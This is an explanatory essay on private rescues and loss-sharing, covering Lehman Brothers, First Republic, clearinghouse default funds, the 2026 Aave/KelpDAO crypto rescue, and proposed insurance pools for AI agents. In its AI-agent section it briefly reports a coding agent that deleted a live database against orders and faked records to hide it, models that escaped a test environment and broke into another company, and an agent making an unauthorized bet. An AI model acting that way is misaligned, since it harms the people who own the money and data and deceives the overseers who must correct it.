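Lehman Brothers had about $600 billion of assets, many of them in real estate, and relied heavily on short-term loans. Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, testified in *Too Big to Fail* that Lehman's trading partners became more reluctant to deal with it from Monday, September 8, 2008. By Thursday, the New York Fed could see that Lehman would soon be unable to pay its debts.

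Wall Street had reason to expect public help, because in March the New York Fed had lent $29 billion so that JPMorgan Chase could buy another investment bank, Bear Stearns, without taking on its least marketable assets. Officials wanted the banks to treat the LTCM rescue as the precedent instead.

The New York Fed's *Liquidation Consortium*, an internal plan dated September 10, proposed inviting the firms that were most exposed to Lehman and likely to stay, because "if one leaves, many more may follow". The chief executives would get at most two hours' notice and would not know who else was coming. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson would tell them that the government was willing to let Lehman fail. The New York Fed would meanwhile decide the most it would lend in support, but keep the figure from the banks. The plan warned that too large a subsidy would give the banks too little reason to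 act.

*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), the official inquiry into Lehman's bankruptcy, describes the government's public refusal to provide money as a bargaining strategy. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, told Valukas that it would have considered lending only if a willing buyer had appeared.

Twelve chief executives met at the New York Fed on the evening of Friday, September 12. Paulson told them, "Not one penny will come from the Government." He asked them to help finance a sale of Lehman and to prepare for its bankruptcy in case the sale fell through. Christopher Cox, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised Lehman, later said most of those present had probably taken Paulson's statement for a negotiating tactic.

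The two possible buyers were Bank of America and the British bank Barclays. On Saturday Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch instead. Barclays was willing to take Lehman without its commercial real estate, which had a face value of $40 billion. CNN Money's *Lehman's books get scrubbed* reports that experts from four of the banks thought this property was worth about $25 billion. That left a gap of $15 billion, or around $1 billion for each bank. The banks complained about "financing a sweetheart deal for one of their competitors", but they kept working on the plan.

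Accounts differ on how firm the banks' offer was. Valukas says they agreed to provide at least $20 billion, and Baxter says about $30 billion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, a chapter of the official report on the crisis, says the consortium failed to agree on a rescue. The accounts may be closer than they seem, because Baxter also says that nobody had settled the structure of the financing. The banks had probably agreed on a sum in principle but had not finalized the terms.

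### What Barclays could not provide

The sale required a guarantee of Lehman's trades as well as money from the other banks. Barclays could not close the purchase immediately, and until it did, Lehman's trading partners needed to know that someone would honor those trades. JPMorgan had given such a guarantee for Bear Stearns, whose partners kept trading with it between March and June. The New York Fed asked Barclays to do the same for Lehman.

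British rules required Barclays to hold a shareholder vote first, which could have taken weeks, and British officials would not waive the requirement. They had warned Paulson on Friday that they would block a deal that put Barclays at too much risk.

The problem also emerged late. Valukas recounts that Barclays told its regulator on Saturday evening that the guarantee made a deal unlikely, and that the regulator's chairman warned Geithner that evening that any proposal would raise significant issues. But Baxter said the New York Fed learned only late on Sunday that the guarantee had become a problem. According to CNN Money (2008), Geithner regretted that the British decision had not come on Friday, when the bankers would still have had time to find another solution.

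Baxter argued that the Fed could not legally give the guarantee itself, because the guarantee would have been unlimited and Lehman lacked enough collateral to secure it. He also thought a public guarantee would have weakened the deal. If Lehman's condition had worsened, taxpayers would have borne the cost while Barclays could still walk away. The economist Laurence Ball maintains that the Fed did have the authority to rescue Lehman, and that doubts about its authority were not why it held back.

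By Baxter's and Valukas's accounts, the banks were ready to pay even though some of the money would help a rival, so free riding did not prevent the sale. Their willingness fits Leitner's argument, since they were exposed to Lehman and feared the effects of its failure. The models are less useful for understanding the guarantee, because they assume that everyone knows what a rescue will cost.

Uncertainty about the cost can remove the gain from a rescue even if no firm refuses to contribute. Suppose that saving the debtor in the ten-firm example might cost either 300 or 700, with equal odds. The average is 500, so each firm's expected share is 50, the same amount it would lose if the debtor failed. The bankers faced a much harder problem because they could not agree on whether Lehman was solvent. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission years later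 that he still did not know whether it had been.

LTCM's rescuers faced less uncertainty because they put in a fixed sum, took control of the fund themselves and did not need a buyer. The New York Fed first considered a similar plan for Lehman, in which the consortium would put in enough capital to wind the firm down in an orderly way. But Lehman had more than seven times the assets LTCM had when it was rescued, and the New York Fed recognized that the consortium would have to take control of offices around the world within days.

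The banks' behavior only partly fits the model of Bernard and colleagues. If most of the bankers thought Paulson was bluffing, as Cox recalled, they should have offered nothing. They may have been less sure than he remembered, or considered roughly $1 billion each a cheap precaution. According to Cox, the bankers were also surprised that there was no public money. The model doesn't allow for this kind of mistake, because everyone in it knows in advance what the regulator will do.

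Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15. The New York Fed kept lending against collateral to Lehman's American brokerage so that it could wind down gradually, and Barclays bought most of that business within days. Lehman's British brokerage closed at once, which froze its clients' positions. On September 16 the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. According to Baxter, the Fed did so because AIG, unlike Lehman, had enough good collateral. Even so, the loan made it harder to believe that officials would refuse public money in the future.

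### Eleven banks and First Republic

First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy customers, came under pressure after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023. Both banks had large deposits above the $250,000 federal insurance limit. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, call this kind of contagion "guilt by similarity", because people begin to doubt any firm that resembles one that has failed.

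On March 16, eleven large banks announced that they would deposit $30 billion in First Republic, after talks between Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Dimon. Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo put in $5 billion each, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $2.5 billion each, and five others $1 billion each. The deposits were uninsured and were to stay for at least 120 days.

The attempt to rescue First Republic combined private deposits from other banks with public lending. First Republic disclosed that its borrowing from the Federal Reserve had reached $109 billion in the days before the deposits, several times the amount the banks provided.

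First Republic's first-quarter results, published on April 24, showed that the $30 billion from the eleven banks had offset less than a third of other customers' withdrawals. Deposits had fallen from $176 billion at the end of 2022 to $104 billion at the end of March, including the $30 billion, so other customers had withdrawn about $100 billion.

The deposits also did not improve First Republic's solvency, because they increased its cash and its debts by the same amount. It had made many long-term mortgage loans at low interest rates, which lost value when rates rose. At the end of 2022, the market value of its real estate loans was about $19 billion below their book value, while its equity was only about $17 billion. If it could have kept its cheap deposits, it might have held the loans until borrowers repaid them. But it had to replace those deposits with borrowing at much higher rates,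 which reduced what it earned on the mortgages.

Regulators closed First Republic on May 1 and sold it to JPMorgan, which repaid the $25 billion that the other ten banks had deposited. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $13 billion. The eleven banks would probably have lost much of their money if they had invested it as capital, as LTCM's creditors did.

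Their choice is consistent with the model of Bernard and colleagues. Days earlier the government had protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including the uninsured, so the eleven banks had reason to think that their deposits were fairly safe. They had less reason to cover the shortfall in First Republic's balance sheet if they expected the authorities to step in. However, banks also pay for the insurance fund, so regulators could make them share a loss afterwards. Anderson and colleagues note that regulators planned special fees on other banks to recover the cost of protecting Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors.

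The deposits may still have helped First Republic stay open for another six weeks. Anderson and colleagues suggest that without such transfers the Federal Reserve might have had to lend more. It is hard to tell whether the deposits kept the panic from spreading, because the Fed had opened a new emergency lending program for banks a few days earlier.

### Clearinghouses that collect the money first

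Modern derivatives clearinghouses collect money from their members before any of them fails, so they do not have to search for volunteers at the last minute. When two members agree on a trade, the clearinghouse becomes the counterparty to both, so it must pay one if the other defaults.

Each clearinghouse member posts margin, which covers losses on its own trades, and also pays into a shared default fund. If a member fails, the clearinghouse typically uses that member's margin first, then the member's contribution to the fund, then some of the clearinghouse's own capital, and finally the other members' contributions. If the fund runs out, the clearinghouse can usually call on the members for more, up to a limit. Anderson and colleagues compare such calls to the pooling of reserves in 1873.

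A failed member's margin is often enough to cover its losses. When Lehman failed, the London clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet took over its interest rate swaps, with a total face value of about $9 trillion. It closed them out using only Lehman's margin, so no other member had to pay.

Einar Aas's default in September 2018 was more costly. Aas, a Norwegian trader, cleared his own trades as a member of Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. He had bet that the gap between German and Nordic electricity prices would narrow. On September 10 the gap widened sharply, and he could not supply the extra margin that Nasdaq Clearing demanded. The clearing house declared him in default the next day and auctioned his positions to other members.

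The sale used up Aas's collateral and left a further loss of €114 million. Nasdaq covered €7 million from its own capital, and the remaining €107 million came from the other members' contributions to the default fund. The members could not refuse, because the clearinghouse already held the money.

This arrangement stops members from withdrawing when a rescue is needed, but it makes them depend on how well the clearinghouse measures risk. Nasdaq Clearing had set Aas's margin too low, and his losses alone consumed about two-thirds of the fund, which members then had to refill within days. If several members had failed at once, the survivors would have had to refill the fund when they were likely to be short of cash.

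## April 2026: crypto lending protocols rescue one another

A derivatives clearinghouse can cover a member's default because it already holds the members' money. Crypto lenders had set aside much less by April 2026, when a theft at one project left another with a large shortfall. They had to raise most of the money afterwards, in public and partly by vote.

These lenders belonged to decentralized finance, or DeFi, in which software holds customers' money and lends it under fixed rules. The software runs on blockchains, shared public records of who owns what. At Aave, the largest DeFi lender, depositors put a cryptocurrency such as ether (ETH) into a common pool. Anyone can borrow from the pool by pledging other crypto assets worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, outside traders can repay the loan and take the collateral at a discount, a process called liquidation.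 No central bank backs Aave, and no government insures its deposits. Owners of its token, AAVE, vote on its rules and on how to spend its treasury.

### A theft at KelpDAO and a hole at Aave

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH against ether that its customers deposit. On April 18, 2026, thieves took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. This left too little ether to back the rsETH circulating on networks linked to Ethereum's main network, such as Arbitrum and Mantle. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), the thieves pledged 89,567 of the tokens at Aave and borrowed about $193 million against them, debt they had no reason to repay.

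Aave's loss depended on how KelpDAO divided its own loss among rsETH holders. If KelpDAO spread it over every holder, each rsETH would lose about 15 percent of its value. Collateral of $100 behind a $93 loan would be worth $85, leaving Aave $8 short. If only holders on the linked networks bore the loss, their tokens would lose about 74 percent of their value. The same collateral would be worth $26, leaving Aave $67 short. Across all the affected loans, the report estimated the shortfall at $123.7 million in the first case and $230.1 million in the second.

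Aave's treasury held $181 million, but $54 million of that was in AAVE tokens, whose price fell by more than 20 percent within a day of the theft. The remaining $127 million would barely have covered the smaller loss.

### The run on Aave

Bloomberg Law's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) puts the withdrawals at $10 billion. ForkLog's *DeFi protocols muster tens of thousands of ETH to shore up Aave* cites a $17.2 billion fall in deposits by April 24, though part of that may reflect borrowers who used their deposits to repay loans.

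A member of Aave's forum explained that depositors hurried to withdraw because each withdrawal increased the potential loss for those who stayed. If a pool with deposits of 1,000 ETH has a loss of 50 ETH, each depositor stands to lose 5 percent. If some depositors then withdraw 400 ETH in full, the same loss falls on the remaining 600 ETH, and each remaining depositor stands to lose 8.3 percent.

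By April 20, borrowers had taken nearly all the ether from Aave's pools on five networks, leaving less than $20 in each. Depositors could withdraw only when a borrower repaid, which resembled a suspension of withdrawals, though nobody had decided on one. The empty pools also put healthy loans at risk, because a trader who liquidated a loan backed by ether would receive a claim on the pool instead of ether. Aave estimated that a 30 percent fall in the price of ether would push $217 million of loans on Ethereum into liquidation.

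Aave's software normally raises interest rates as a pool empties, which encourages borrowers to repay and rewards depositors for waiting. On April 19, Aave's risk managers instead cut the top rate on four networks to 3 percent, from between 8.5 and 10.5 percent, so that borrowers could afford to keep their loans. As a result, depositors with no connection to rsETH earned less on money they could not withdraw.

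Aave had an insurance fund, called Umbrella, in which investors earned rewards for agreeing to absorb losses. Its ether section held about $54 million, but by April 20 investors had given notice to withdraw 80 percent of it, and the notice period was only 20 days. The incident report recommended freezing the fund to prevent these withdrawals. Umbrella also covered only Aave's main market on Ethereum, so it would have paid nothing if the losses had fallen on the linked networks.

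### Gifts, loans and recovered ether

On April 23 Aave announced DeFi United, a joint fund to restore the ether backing rsETH. The founder of the data service DefiLlama warned that unless the whole shortfall was filled, Aave might have to decide which markets to save and which to let fail, and might face lawsuits over the decision (Le 2026, *Aave Launches "DeFi United" Fund as Lido, EtherFi, and Kulechov Pledge ETH*).

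The fund's plan appears in TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update*, a proposal by a firm that manages finances for Aave. KelpDAO had recovered 43,168 ETH of the original 163,183 ETH shortfall, which left 120,015 ETH to find. The table shows the plan as of April 24, when 1,000 ETH was worth about $2.3 million.

| Source | ETH | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen ether frozen on Arbitrum | 30,766 | Recovery |
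| Liquidation of the thieves' positions at Aave and another lender, Compound | Up to 14,168 | Recovery |
| Eight firms and individuals | 14,570 | Gifts |
| Aave's treasury | 25,000 | Gift, subject to a vote |
| Mantle, a linked network | Up to 30,000 | Loan to Aave |
| Still to find | About 5,500 | – |

Recoveries, including KelpDAO's, covered 54 percent of the original shortfall. The largest item in the table was the ether frozen on Arbitrum. Nine of the twelve members of the network's Security Council, which has emergency powers, voted to move the thieves' ether to a wallet that only Arbitrum's governance could open. This provided twice as much as the first eight donors had promised.

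Under the plan, Aave would give 25,000 ETH and owe Mantle up to 30,000 more, so it could end up paying 55,000 of the roughly 75,000 ETH that nobody expected to recover. Later gifts would go towards repaying Mantle and would not reduce Aave's 25,000. TokenLogic wanted that figure fixed so that Aave would not have to wait for other donors to decide. The fund also needed short-term loans because the frozen ether and the thieves' collateral would take weeks to turn into usable money.

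The reported total of aid rose quickly, from 43,500 ETH on April 24 to 132,650 ETH (about $303 million) in Edge's *The DeFi Bailout*, which included up to 30,000 ETH from the software company Consensys. These totals overstate the help. AMBCrypto noted that an intermediate total of 69,642 ETH combined gifts, loans and deposits meant to make withdrawals easier, and that only the gifts permanently reduced the shortfall. Mantle's loan made up 30,000 of the first 43,500 ETH.

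### Rescue by vote

In 1907, J. P. Morgan raised $25 million within minutes from bankers who could commit their firms on the spot. Several of DeFi United's contributors first had to ask their token holders, who vote in proportion to the tokens they own. At Aave, a proposal goes from a public forum to a preliminary vote and then to a binding vote.

Votes by token holders were slow, and small groups with emergency powers made the urgent decisions. Aave's guardians froze new borrowing against rsETH about an hour and a half after the theft, and Arbitrum's council acted within three days. Arbitrum's token holders did not approve the release of the frozen ether until May, with 90.96 percent in favor, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Mantle's token holders also approved their loan in May.

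A vote overcomes free riding within a project, because token holders who oppose a payment still bear their share of it, but it cannot make another project pay. Aave's voters also lacked full information. The proposal asked them to let Aave Labs, which develops the software, pledge treasury assets and future revenue as security for loans, but left the exact limits for later. One forum member complained that Aave Labs would use its own votes to push the payment through and that the decision had already been made.

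### Why rivals paid

Lido, which issues its own ether-based token, warned that depositors in one of its investment products could lose up to about 9,000 ETH if the shortfall remained. It proposed to give up to 2,500 ETH, but only, Le reported, as part of a package that closed the whole gap. This condition protected Lido from paying into a rescue that failed anyway. It also resembled the all-or-nothing rule in Leitner's model, although Lido was too small a contributor for its refusal alone to stop the rescue.

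Mantle had even more reason to help. If the losses had fallen on the linked networks, Aave's ether pool on Mantle would have lost 71 percent of its deposits. The Mantle Core Contributor Team, in *[PASSED] MIP-34*, promised that the loan would turn "a moment of crisis for others into a strategic financial and partnership victory". Mantle would earn one percentage point more than the usual return on ether held through Lido, for up to three years, and control the votes of 130,000 AAVE tokens.

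In return for a loan of roughly $69 million in ether from Mantle, Aave would pledge at least $11 million of its tokens and 5 percent of its revenue. At 2025 revenue of $145 million, that share would come to about $22 million over three years, so the two pledges together were worth less than half of the loan. Mantle also had first claim on the borrowed ether, but this would protect it only until Aave spent the ether. One Mantle forum member called the loan a bad investment, and another asked how ether in a wallet controlled by Mantle could help anyone.

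Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, pledged 5,000 ETH of his own, more than a third of the first gifts. Morgan's recorded pledges in 1907 came to less than 2 percent of the money he organized. Kulechov's wealth and reputation were presumably tied to Aave, so he had much to lose, but his large pledge also made it harder to accuse Aave's backers of wanting only other people's money. EtherFi, a competitor of KelpDAO, matched his pledge. Edge interprets this as a sign that EtherFi saw the failure as a threat to the systems all these projects share.

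The pledges were public, but some projects joined without naming a sum. A competitor could also benefit by staying out. SparkLend, another lender, took in more than $1 billion of deposits after the theft as customers moved their money.

### The ether came back, but most of the deposits did not

Aave's token holders voted to liquidate the thieves' positions without any loss to Umbrella's investors. KelpDAO reopened on May 14. About five weeks after the theft, it put the last 20,374 rsETH into the reserve, and its monitoring page showed ether worth 100.01 percent of the tokens, according to Parameter (2026).

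The full reserve shows that enough money arrived, but not how much each contributor paid. Parameter reports that Aave contributed funds. It is unclear how much of Mantle's loan Aave drew or whether it has repaid any. In May, when withdrawals had resumed on several other networks, depositors on Mantle were still waiting for Aave to finish the loan agreement.

Holders of rsETH recovered the backing for their tokens, and Aave's depositors appear to have escaped a permanent loss. The donors and Aave's token holders bore the cost, and the token holders also went without the AAVE purchases that normally supported the token's price. Depositors lost interest payments and access to their money, in some cases for weeks. One complained on Aave's forum that he had never owned rsETH but that his positions were "starting to get risky" while his ether was frozen.

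On May 1, lawyers for families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served Arbitrum with an order not to move the frozen ether. According to Unchained, they argued that creditors could seize the ether as North Korean property because investigators had blamed North Korean hackers for the theft. A federal court in New York later let the transfer to Aave go ahead, but The Defiant notes that the ruling did not decide whether the creditors could take the money afterward. If the courts let them, part of the rescue would be undone, and the loss would be larger than the 25,000 ETH that TokenLogic asked Aave to give.

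Some evidence suggests that the fund calmed depositors. An analyst quoted by ForkLog said on April 24 that money had stopped leaving Aave in the hours since the first pledges. But the Arbitrum freeze had already reduced the likely loss, and some depositors could not have withdrawn anyway. The rescue also did not bring back the money that had left. Aave's assets, net of loans, fell from about $26.4 billion before the theft to $14 billion on April 24, and were still about $14 billion when KelpDAO's reserve was full again.

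### Whether the rescue rewarded carelessness

Some of Aave's token holders objected that they were paying for other people's mistakes. Edge argues that they had become insurers of collateral they had not chosen, and that each rescue makes the next one harder to refuse. The first claim understates Aave's responsibility, because Aave's own rules turned KelpDAO's security failure into a loss for Aave's depositors. In the debate under TokenLogic's proposal, forum member Robby Greenfield pointed out that Aave had let customers borrow up to 93 percent of the value of their rsETH, even though the token's backing depended on a single point of failure.

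Greenfield supported the rescue on condition that Aave first adopt stricter rules for collateral. He noted that Aave had covered a loss of $1.9 million in 2022 without systemic reforms. The new gift, worth $57.5 million, was 30 times as large. Others replied that depositors could not wait for new rules, and one compared the demand to making a drowning child admit his mistake before pulling him out. Rescuers can usually impose conditions most easily during a panic, while the money is still needed, but delay also does the most harm then.

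Future victims could not be certain of a rescue, however. When Celsius, Voyager and Three Arrows Capital collapsed in 2022, no coalition of crypto firms saved them. Users who had lost money in an earlier theft at another project, Harmony, complained on Aave's forum that they had never been compensated. Aave's size and links with other projects seem to have mattered more than any general promise of rescue, so moral hazard is clearest among large lenders and their depositors.

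One forum member suggested that every project wanting Aave to accept its token should pay into a permanent insurance fund, but no such fund appears to have existed by early December. In November LlamaRisk, a risk consultancy that advises Aave, proposed limiting the risk instead by freezing the use of rsETH and three other tokens in Aave's main market, according to Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026). Almost seven months after the theft, customers still had $1.03 billion of loans there against $1.33 billion of these tokens.

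## 2025 and 2026: private funds proposed to pay for AI agents' failures

In April 2026, the crypto lenders had to find money after a theft. An AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps with little supervision, can lose its owner's money without a theft, for example by making the wrong trade. Insurers now sell a few policies against such losses, and researchers have proposed larger private funds to cover them.

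### Who bears the loss now

Some losses from AI agents' failures are small, such as the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay to honor a refund policy its chatbot invented. Others are harder to price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by 37 authors from insurers, AI companies and research groups such as GovAI, describes one such case. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite orders to freeze all changes, and faked about 4,000 records to hide the deletion.

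In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and therefore had little leverage. Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing power for community defenses, and OpenAI did not agree.

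Even customers with a contract can recover little. OpenAI's business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees of the previous 12 months, and other developers have similar terms. A firm that pays $20,000 a year and loses $1 million could recover at most $20,000. The main exception is for claims that the AI infringed someone's intellectual property. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), users are left with uncompensated losses, and having people review an agent's work limits the savings from automation.

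*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg 2026) describes an agent that is told to exchange $10,000 for Canadian dollars but makes an unauthorized bet and loses everything. Lichtenberg writes that nobody has to repay the user. This may be true for people who run an agent on their own account, but a company can owe its customers for what its AI system tells them, as Air Canada did.

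Insurers carry some of the risk without having charged for it. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents came from "silent coverage" under older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. AI developers have little insurance for their size. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle one copyright case.

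### Exclusions and the first policies

Insurers have begun to close the gap in their policies by excluding AI. W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of the technology, so a company could lose its cover if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. Standard exclusions for general liability policies took effect in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers have filed to use exclusions. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own.

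Lucas (*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, 2026) reported in November that AI exclusions were becoming more common in general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover. A month earlier, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, had warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

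Cyber insurance is an uncertain substitute for these funds. Rooprai and Saini (2026) explain in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, but an agent can cause a loss without one. A policy that covers the actions of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, may not cover an agent. Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that agents' risks do not fit neatly into cyber, professional or product liability insurance.

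A few insurers do cover AI failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose launch Fortune (2025) covered, insures customers for up to $50 million if their agents meet its safety standard, which outside testers check every quarter. Armilla offers up to $25 million. Munich Re agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the system exceeds it. These insurers can judge a system most easily when the customer controls it. AXA XL's AI policy, for instance, covers only companies that develop or deploy their own models, not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

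### Escrow and collateral for each job

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling the risk one job at a time. Its Agentic Risk Standard is a set of open-source rules for paying AI agents, and the protection depends on what the user puts at risk.

If an agent writes a report, the user risks only the fee. The user pays it into escrow, an account that a third party controls. The provider (the business that runs the agent) delivers the report, and an evaluator checks it against the signed agreement. If the report passes, the provider receives the fee; otherwise, the user gets it back.

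An agent that exchanges currency needs the user's money before anyone can check the result. For such jobs the standard adds an underwriter, a firm that takes on the risk for a price. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to exchange $10:

1. The user and the provider sign an agreement with a $2 fee, and the user pays the fee into escrow.
2. The provider asks the underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes the user a premium of $0.20 and asks the provider for $1 of collateral.
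3. If both accept, the user pays the premium, the provider locks up the collateral, and the agent receives the $10. If either refuses, the user can cancel or go ahead without cover.
4. The agent makes the exchange, and the provider submits the bank's receipt.
5. The evaluator checks the receipt. If the exchange succeeded, the provider gets the fee and its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, the user gets the fee back and files a claim, which the provider's collateral and the underwriter pay.

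If the whole $10 disappeared, the collateral would cover $1 and the underwriter $9. With a premium of $0.20, the underwriter would break even if about one job in 45 failed.

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) discusses the related idea of tying collateral to an agent's lasting identity. Both schemes resemble the margin that a derivatives clearinghouse collects from its members, but a clearinghouse also has a shared default fund. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, if the collateral is too small, the user depends on a single underwriter.

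### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues tested their rules on 5,000 simulated jobs. The median job put about $55 at risk, and the average chance of losing the money was 15 percent. Users estimated this chance from a provider's past jobs and bought cover if their expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers agreed to post collateral 90 percent of the time when the underwriter asked for almost none, but 10 percent of the time when it asked for the full amount. When a provider refused, half the users went ahead without cover.

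The underwriter set its premium with the formula

premium = p × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ)

where M is the money at risk, p the estimated chance of losing it, σ the share covered by collateral, and λ the underwriter's margin above its expected payouts.

With no margin, users chose cover for 45 percent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 percent, but the underwriter ended with a deficit of $1,412. With a 10 percent margin, it ended with a surplus of $3,419. With a 100 percent margin, users chose cover for only 13 percent of jobs, and their losses fell by 24 percent.

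The 61 percent figure overstates what users gained, because the simulation does not count premiums as losses. If the underwriter charges no margin, users as a group pay about as much in premiums as they get back from it. On average, they gain only from the providers' collateral and from risky jobs that never go ahead. Cover does also protect each user from a single large loss.

The deficit is also only weak evidence that underwriters need a margin to survive. An underwriter that estimates risk perfectly and charges no margin should break even on average, and bad luck in one run could explain a loss of this size. A real underwriter would still need a margin to pay its costs and absorb such losses.

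Poor estimates did much more damage. When the underwriter mistook every risky job for a safe one, its premiums fell to zero, users chose cover for 82 percent of jobs, and it ended with a deficit of $67,483. The simulation still counted every covered user as fully repaid, but a real underwriter would have run out of money and stopped paying.

Good estimates are hard to get because agents change quickly. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so past claims soon become a poor guide. They want insurers to test agents directly, while Xu and colleagues would set prices from records of the steps an agent takes.

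### When many agents fail together

The simulated jobs failed independently of one another. To see why this matters, suppose that Lichtenberg's $10,000 exchange has a 1 percent chance of losing all the money. One of the collateral schedules that Hua and colleagues tested sets

σ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.2)))

which gives 13 percent, or $1,301 of collateral. The underwriter could then lose $8,699. Its expected payout is $87, and with a 20 percent margin the premium is $104.

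In the middle and last columns of the table, the underwriter covers 1,000 of these jobs at once. The middle column assumes that the jobs fail independently. In the last column, all the agents run on the same model, which has a 1 percent chance of a fault that makes every job fail. Such a fault would cause a correlated failure, in which many agents fail at the same time from a shared cause.

| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
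|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one job fails | 1% | 1% |
| Total premiums | $104,000 | $104,000 |
| Average payout | $87,000 | $87,000 |
| Payout in a bad round | $174,000 (20 failures) | $8.7 million (1,000 failures) |
| Chance of a round at least this bad | About 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Money needed beyond premiums | $70,000 | $8.6 million |

The premium formula gives the same price in both cases. But if the shared fault occurred and the underwriter had no other money, each user would get back about $1,405 of the $10,000, almost all of it from the provider's collateral. The underwriter would need more than 80 rounds in a row without the fault to save enough from premiums, and the chance of that is less than half.

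Real agents do share models. Three developers supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers normally pass some of their risk to reinsurers, which insure them. But Leung, Zhang and colleagues point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) that a faulty model could cause losses at many insurers at once. A reinsurer would then receive all their claims together.

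Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at model developers. That would protect the insurers but leave their customers without cover for an event that would hurt most of them at once.

### Pools modeled on shipowners' clubs

In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) proposes that firms exposed to AI risks insure one another, as shipowners have done since 1855 through member-owned mutual clubs. These clubs cover harm to crews, cargo and other people's property. The 12 clubs in the main international group insure more than 90 percent of the world's large commercial ships and share claims above $10 million.

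Afroze would start with separate pools for finance, healthcare and human resources. Members would include both companies that sell AI systems and companies that use them. The law would require large ones to join, such as any organization that uses AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. If membership were voluntary, safer firms might stay out, leaving the pool with the riskiest members, or free ride on its safety work. In 1907 New York's clearinghouse could not compel the trust companies to join.

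Members would pay more if their systems affected more people, and less if they had good safety practices. Professional staff would help members test their systems, and a pool could suspend cover for any member that fell below its standards. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault. The pool would then try to recover the money from any member whose negligence caused the harm.

Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim itself, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. For a claim of $800 million, that pool would pay $50 million, all the pools together would pay $450 million, and reinsurers would pay $300 million.

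Sharing losses does not help if every pool loses the same amount. If a shared fault cost each of the three pools $400 million, each would pay its own first $50 million, and they would split the remaining $1.05 billion equally. Each would then pay another $350 million, for a total of $400 million, the same as without sharing.

Ships are easier to insure together than AI agents that share a model, because ships seldom all sink at once. But many can be lost at once in a war, and CSIS notes that shipowners lost their war-risk liability cover for the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. A mutual for AI might likewise withdraw cover just when many members needed it.

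Afroze's pools would also need a law to protect them from antitrust suits, because competitors would be agreeing on prices and safety rules. Although the money would be private, the state would have to compel some firms to contribute.

### A mutual for the leading developers

Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual for the developers of the most advanced models, since a shared fault would begin with those models. Their precedent is the nuclear industry, where American utilities have a mutual of this kind, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

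CSIS describes a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million of a catastrophe's losses, and an industry-funded pool would pay further losses up to the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would have to contribute $4 billion. Trout and colleagues think private markets could bear losses in the low tens of billions with some strain, and that governments would have to provide most of the cover beyond that.

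A mutual with so few members could know each one well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that developers lend the mutual engineers, as nuclear firms do, because expertise is now concentrated in their own companies. Premiums would be high, but the largest developers could afford them. The paper also recommends that policymakers make sure the mutual can pay claims and resists industry pressure to charge too little.

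*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) attributes the nuclear industry's successful self-regulation partly to peer pressure, since an accident at one company would damage public trust in all of them. AI developers may have a similar interest in one another's safety. A post for LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that competing developers spend too little on safety research because rivals share the benefit, and that insurers are often better placed to fund this research.

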